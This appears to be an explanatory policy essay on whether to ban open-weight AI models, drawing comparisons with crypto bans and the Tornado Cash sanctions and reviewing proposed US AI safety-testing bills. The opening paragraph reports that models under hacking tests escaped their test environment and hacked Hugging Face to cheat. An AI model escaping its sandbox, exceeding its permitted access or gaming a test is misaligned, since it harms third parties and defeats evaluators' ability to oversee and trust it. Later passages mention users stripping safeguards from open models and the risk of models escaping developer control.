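The best example of a loss comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading American models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker.

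The staff then ran GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own hardware. Uren quotes them as saying the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and did "in hours what would usually take days". None of the company's sensitive data left its machines.

A ban on business use or possession would have made this illegal, while a hosting ban would not have affected it. But this is only one incident, and American developers could also meet this need by publishing a capable enough open model, or providers could give trusted defenders a less restricted hosted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. Vetting takes time, though, and a company under attack may not have applied in advance. It may also be unwilling to send its passwords and customer records to anyone else.

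Researchers have fewer substitutes for open-weight models. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and AISI says this includes work by one of its own teams. A hosted model returns only its answers, so an outside scientist cannot examine the calculations that produced them. According to Brookings, companies that want to adapt a finished model to their own needs also have fewer substitutes. A law could exempt licensed researchers, but large institutions would get licences more easily than students would.

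The letter's signatories think open models help defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the reverse is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to produce and distribute. Neither side has much evidence, and the answer may differ by field, since a company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days of learning about it.

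### How a model file differs from a coin

A downloaded model resembles a coin in an unhosted wallet, but the differences matter more for predicting what a ban would do.

| | Crypto | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| What a user needs after a ban | Someone to trade with | The file and a machine |
| When a regulated business is involved | When the user buys or sells for ordinary money | When the user rents or buys powerful hardware |
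| What others can observe | Transfers on a public blockchain, and bank payments | Usually nothing |
| What happens when other users leave | Prices get worse and trades take longer | Existing copies work as well as before |
| What happens as time passes | The coin works as before | The model falls behind newer ones |
| What was already hidden before the ban | Trades through brokers, chat groups and cash | All use on private machines |

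Most of these differences make a model ban harder to enforce. As with hosted models, users don't need a trading partner or a bank. Nobody can freeze or recall a model file on another person's disk, whereas a regulator can freeze many stablecoins.

The hardware needed to run the largest open models makes a ban easier to enforce. Stored at four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten chips, and an operator would probably use two servers with eight chips each. At $25,000 a chip, that is $400,000 before the cost of the rest of the servers. Very few individuals will spend that much. The chip makers and cloud companies discussed in the previous section are therefore a chokepoint for the largest open models, even though the weights are free to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks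 of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

People can get around this chokepoint, however. If H200s rent for $3 an hour each, anyone with a credit card could run K3 for about $48 an hour and, like the hospital in the earlier example, keep the requests private. Someone willing to wait for very slow answers can also keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory. Many open models are small enough to run on a laptop. They are less capable, but developers keep making small models that can do what only large ones could do a year or two earlier.

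The last row of the table may be the most important. When a trader in Lagos moved from an exchange to a WhatsApp group, the authorities lost information they used to have. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own server gives the government no information, so a ban cannot take any away. Only use that currently goes through a host can become hidden, and much of that would probably move to another hosted model, as most of Fable 5's users seem to have done in June. A model ban could therefore hide less activity than the crypto bans did, even though it would be harder to enforce.

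A ban on open-weight models would also be nearly impossible to evaluate. Chainalysis can try to estimate hidden crypto trading in China because the transfers are on a public ledger. Nobody has comparable data on private use of AI models, before or after a ban. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one download can serve a company with 10,000 employees or sit unused on a disk.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

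The closest precedent for banning published code also comes from crypto. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where coins came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a pool with other people's deposits and keeps a secret code. Later, the user proves from a new address that they hold the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which, and the program pays out. Its developers had given up the power to change it or switch it off.

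On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, although that was roughly the total of all deposits, including lawful ones. GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts. The program kept running because it was on thousands of computers around the world, and a professor at Johns Hopkins University put the code back online. A few weeks later Treasury explained that Americans could copy and publish the code but not transact with the program, so the measure was closer to a ban on use than a ban on publishing.

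Chainalysis found that the value of crypto flowing into Tornado Cash fell by about two-thirds in the 30 days after Treasury announced sanctions on it. The price of ether fell only modestly in those weeks, so it explains little of the drop. Deposits recovered in 2024, while the sanctions were still in force. That November, a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury had exceeded its powers, because code that nobody can own or control is not property that the government can block. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Dollar volumes since then don't reliably show the effect of lifting them, because the price of ether roughly tripled between April and August.

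The sanctions sharply reduced use for a time even though the government could not remove the code. Two of the reasons for this drop do not apply to AI models. Lawful users eventually wanted to move their coins back to an exchange, and exchanges were wary of coins that had been through a sanctioned program. The program also hides each user among the others, so it became less useful as people left. A ban would probably have less effect on people who already have a copy of K3, since their copy would work just as well if others stopped using theirs, and no exchange would inspect its output.

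The sanctions may have deterred lawful users more than criminals. An ordinary saver who wanted privacy had good reason to stop, but North Korean hackers were already under sanctions and had little more to lose. If so, total use could fall by two-thirds while criminal use fell by much less.

Governments had more power over the developers than over the code. A Dutch court convicted one developer of money laundering in 2024, and an American jury convicted another in 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Such penalties could well stop American companies from publishing model weights, but they would not affect a developer in Beijing. Sanctions on Moonshot might also raise a question like the one the appeals court decided, because the company has no control over copies of K3 on other people's machines.

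### How far open models trail closed ones

A ban on publishing model weights is more valuable if open models would otherwise come close to the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability between the two. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to complete a long series of steps without help.

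GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests of that kind. It also reported on only two recent open models, neither of which was K3, and it warns against applying the result beyond hacking.

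Estimates for general ability are similar. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, in November 2025. But the margin of error for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159. If its true score was about 148, the lag was eight months, because OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached that level in August 2025.

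An earlier AISI estimate, reported by techUK, put the gap at 4 to 8 months. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put it at less than a year. All the estimates put the gap at months rather than years. It is less certain that the gap is closing, because the ranges overlap and each estimate depends on a handful of models.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models can look for weaknesses before everyone has an equally capable model that nobody monitors. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen so far, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would have reached that level between August and November. AISI says its results do not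 predict whether they would.

The value of a longer gap before open models catch up depends on how fast defenders can work. If they find and fix half of the remaining software flaws every three months, 40% of the flaws are left after four months and 20% after seven, so the extra three months halves the damage an attacker could do. If defences against a biological attack take three years to halve the danger, 93% of it remains after four months and 87% after seven, so the extra time does little to improve preparedness. It would still postpone any attack, which matters a great deal if the attack could kill millions.

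Bans on hosting, business use or possession would do little to widen this gap, because they do not slow the release of new models, except perhaps by reducing their developers' income. An American ban on publishing would also do little while the leading open models are Chinese. If the United States and China both stopped publication, the best open models would stay at about the level of the last one released, and the gap would grow by roughly a month every month. Existing copies would remain as dangerous as they are now to anyone who had not prepared, but defenders would have a growing advantage over attackers who relied on those copies, because their tools would keep improving.

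### Safety tests as an alternative

Most recent proposals in Congress would regulate dangerous models, whether open or closed. In July, two House members from different parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a plan for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). That same month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

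Anthropic sent lawmakers its own draft AI safety law in October. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

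The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces plans for civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The three released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026).

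*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two rival bills. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but like the other two bills, it would let the government block dangerous models.

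A compulsory test amounts to a publishing ban for any open-weight model that fails it. Biometric Update reports that a 2025 Senate bill would have prohibited developers from releasing any model, including an open-source one, unless they complied with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Testing has an advantage over a general ban because harmless models could still be released. Amodei argues that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk, rather than lawmakers assuming that they do.

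Open models still need a different kind of test because users can often strip out their safeguards, so examiners have to measure what the models could do without them. Examiners also need to find any flaws before release. Just Security suggests that officials could withdraw an approved model from the market if later tests revealed a flaw, but withdrawal would work only for American hosts and businesses, not for people who had already downloaded the model. Slater points out that many AI proposals assume one company controls a product and everything people do with it, which is often untrue of open-source software. In California, open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to change some bills for this reason. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to others. If this liability covered copies a developer could neither see nor update, it might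 discourage developers from publishing even models that had passed the tests.

Foreign developers could refuse to take part in testing. The Just Security proposal would then keep their models off the American market, which amounts to a ban on hosting and business use for untested models. China already requires companies to get approval before offering an AI model to the public there, though its test mainly concerns political content. The US government can test Moonshot's K3 without the company's consent by downloading the weights, and the US standards agency has already carried out a preliminary analysis. But once the weights are available, criminals can download them too. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks, because it would also face them.

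The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If open models stay no more than seven months behind closed ones, then even if the bill became law tomorrow, anyone could download a model as capable as today's best closed models about a year before most of the rules applied.
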